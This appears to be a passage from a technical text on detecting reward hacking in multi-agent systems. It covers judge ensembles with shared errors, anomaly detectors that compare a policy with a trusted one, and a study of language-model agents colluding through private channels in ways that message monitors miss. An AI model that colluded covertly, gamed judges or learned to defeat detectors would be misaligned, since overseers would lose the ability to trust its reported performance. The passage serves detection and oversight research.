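Several judges with different weaknesses are harder to fool than one. If their scores for a piece of work differ widely, at least one judge must be wrong. Designers can therefore average the scores for training and have people review the cases where the scores differ most.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate what this achieves. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other. If no judge is consistently harsher than the others, the variance of the averaged error and the expected disagreement are

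$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

| Judges | Correlation of errors | Variance of averaged error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 σ² | 0.80 σ² |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 σ² | 0.40 σ² |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.51 σ² | 0.50 σ² |
| 5 | 1 | 1.00 σ² | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.5 between judges, the average score from a hundred judges is less reliable than the average from two independent ones. As the correlation rises, the average becomes less reliable, even though the judges appear to agree more.

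Optimisation makes the remaining error matter more. Suppose a generator produces $K$ candidates and the designers keep the one with the highest average score. If the errors are light-tailed and the judges have no constant bias, that candidate's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$ on average, where $v$ is the variance of the averaged error in the Gaussian case. With $\sigma = 0.1$, five judges and 100 candidates, this limit is 0.14 if the errors are independent and 0.24 if their correlation is 0.5. The selected candidate's true quality may fall short of the best candidate's by up to twice this limit.

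Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all of them share. Suppose five judges all give a program 0.9. Either the program deserves 0.9, or it deserves 0.4 and every judge overrates it by 0.5. The scores and the level of disagreement are the same in both cases. Earlier experiments had found that averaging scores does not remove shared errors. It follows from the proof that adding judges or comparing them more cleverly cannot solve the problem without outside information or further assumptions.

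Such errors arise in the door example if the designers fit five additive rewards to the same record, because all five give 20 when both robots carry. Rewards with an interaction term could give different values for that case, unless the fitting method left the term at zero in all of them. Judges with the same training data or architecture may share weaknesses for similar reasons.

An outside measure of quality, such as a person's score, has its own errors. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in this measure looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges. Designers can exclude this noise by using two measures with independent errors. They compute the judges' errors once against each measure, then take the covariance between the two sets of errors. This works best when the measures come from different mechanisms, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge, because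 two similar language models might make the same mistakes.

### Comparing a finished policy with a trusted one

In 2022, Pan and colleagues proposed Polynomaly, a benchmark for testing how well detectors identify bad policies without access to the true reward. Each detector receives a trusted policy, which people have judged acceptable but not the best possible, and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. The benchmark has 74 policies from the traffic and pandemic simulations. One of the researchers labelled them using the true reward and left out ambiguous cases.

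The detectors run the unknown policy and regularly ask what the trusted policy would do in the same state. One measure of the difference between their action probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define as

$$H(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\big)^2.$$

The anomaly score is either the mean of these distances over the run or their range. The table gives the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen problematic policy has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, where guessing would give 50.

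| Task and error in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0 | 76.2 |
| Merge, speed measured only near the ramp | 9 of 16 | 74.6 | 57.1 |
| Merge, average speed | 7 of 23 | 55.4 | 71.4 |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9 | 74.1 |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 59.5 | 88.1 |

Neither detector works in every task, and with so few policies each figure is very uncertain. A third detector, based on the mean Jensen-Shannon divergence, did about as well as the mean Hellinger distance in the first four tasks and worse than guessing in the pandemic task. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's F1 score at its best threshold. In the first task this is 0.82 for all three, but flagging every policy would give the same score, since 7 of the 10 are problematic.

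The mean did about as well as guessing for the average-speed proxy, which leads cars to park on the ramp. This is possibly because parking differs little from normal behaviour at any one moment, which also weakens penalties on action probabilities. If a trusted driver would move off with probability 0.2 each second, the Hellinger distance from a parked car is only 0.11, however long the car waits. Comparing occupancy measures would show the difference.

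A policy may be far from the trusted policy because it is faulty or because it is much better, so designers have to inspect the policies that the detector flags. If they train against the detector instead, the policy may learn to defeat it, so Pan and colleagues say that such a detector would have to withstand deliberate attack.

### Reading messages and measuring actions

When the agents are language models, designers can also read the agents' messages to each other. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading these messages is enough to detect collusion, in which some agents coordinate against the team's objective. They used existing models without further training, so their results do not come from optimising a learned reward. But designers auditing a trained team face the same choice about which evidence to rely on.

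The agents assign patients and resources in hospitals, divide software tasks, or schedule meetings. They discuss their plans, then choose their actions in a single step, for which a program can calculate the best joint action. Nakamura and colleagues measure each agent's regret, which is how much more reward its best choice would have earned it, given what the others did. The coalition's advantage is the mean regret of the other agents minus the mean regret of the coalition. For instance, if neither of two coalition members could have done better and the other agents could each have earned 2 more points, the advantage is 2. A language-model judge separately rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

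In the main experiment, the researchers give two agents a private channel and compare the results with a control group that has only a public one. The two agents have ordinary instructions in one condition and instructions to maximise their joint reward in the other.

| Change from the control group | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
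| Models with a judge score at least 1 higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Models with a larger rise in the judge's score did not tend to have a larger rise in advantage. The correlations were −0.24 and −0.14, too weak to mean much with 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "hidden collusion" for a gain in advantage without suspicious messages. They also found collusion "on paper", in which agents plan to collude but often don't act on the plan. Monitoring only the messages would miss hidden collusion and raise false alarms about collusion on paper.

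The evidence for hidden collusion under ordinary instructions is weaker than it appears in the table. If the private channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more of 19 models about a third of the time, and in 15 or more less than 1 per cent of the time. The private channel also lets the pair communicate more, so part of its effect may not come from secrecy.

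Collusion may not show in the team's overall result. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of resources usually gained an advantage when told to favour themselves, yet the whole team's regret stayed as low as it was without collusion. Reading the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both significantly reduced collusion.

To measure actions this way, auditors must know the intended objective, be able to calculate alternatives and know which agents belong to the coalition. For a team with a shared reward, they must also use the true reward. When both robots carry at the door, either could raise the true reward by 20 by holding instead. Neither could raise the learned reward by acting differently, so their regret under that reward would be zero.

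### Replacing agents and mixing teams

Teams also allow tests that a single agent doesn't. Designers can replace one member with a demonstrator, or train two teams separately and exchange members. A team that works only with its original members has learned patterns of behaviour that outsiders don't know. Urgun and Gungor note that research on coordination with unfamiliar partners has documented many such patterns that fail to generalise.

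This need not be reward hacking. Suppose one team at the door hacks the additive reward, with both robots always carrying, while in a good team A always carries and B always holds. In each team, the designers replace B with a demonstrator who is used to taking turns and carries half the time, without knowing what A will do. They also exchange members with a second training run. The hacking team's second run learned the same behaviour, while the good team's learned the opposite roles, with A holding and B carrying.

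| Test | Hacking team, learned reward | Hacking team, true reward | Good team, learned reward | Good team, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 20 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| B replaced by the demonstrator | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Members exchanged, average of both pairs | 20 | −10 | 10 | −5 |

The good team does worse in both tests because newcomers have not learned how its members divide roles. The hacking team's true reward improves when a demonstrator joins and stays the same when the team exchanges members with another run, since both runs learned the same hack. We therefore cannot tell whether a team is hacking by checking if its true reward drops when members are replaced.

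Telling the demonstrator about the convention helps separate the two cases. A demonstrator who knows that A always carries will hold the door, so the good team keeps its true reward of 10 and the hacking team's true reward rises from −10 to 10. If a team still does badly with an informed partner, the partner may be unable to follow the convention, or the remaining agents may be faulty. Even a harmless convention matters if people or new robots will later join the team.

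Designers should also compare how often the agents and the demonstrators take each joint action, because each agent can match its demonstrator while the combination is wrong. Urgun and Gungor use normalised mutual information, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's, from 0 for independent choices to 1 for complete dependence. It is 1 for demonstrators who take turns at the door and 0 for robots that each copy one of them. The measure can't replace a comparison of joint actions, because it would also be 1 for robots that both carry in half of the attempts and both hold in the rest, with an average true reward of −5. If both always carry, it is undefined because their actions never vary.

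In larger teams, most joint actions occur too rarely to count reliably, so designers can count the combinations of actions that each pair of agents takes instead. Five agents with six actions each have 7,776 possible joint actions, but their ten pairs have only 36 combinations each, which leaves 360 frequencies to compare. This would reveal two agents that get in each other's way, but not a problem that appears only when three agents act together.

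### Information from outside the proxy

All of these methods need information about what people wanted that the proxy does not contain. EPIC needs a reward to compare with, and Polynomaly needs a policy that people have approved. Stress tests need someone who knows whether an edit made the work better or worse. More computation cannot replace this information because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, a good team and one that every judge overrates can receive the same scores.

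A little outside information can be enough if it concerns the right behaviour, like the single scored attempt that corrected the robots' reward. Designers have to keep some of this information out of training. If they add the independent scores or the detector's alarms to the reward, these become part of the proxy, and the team can learn to satisfy them too.
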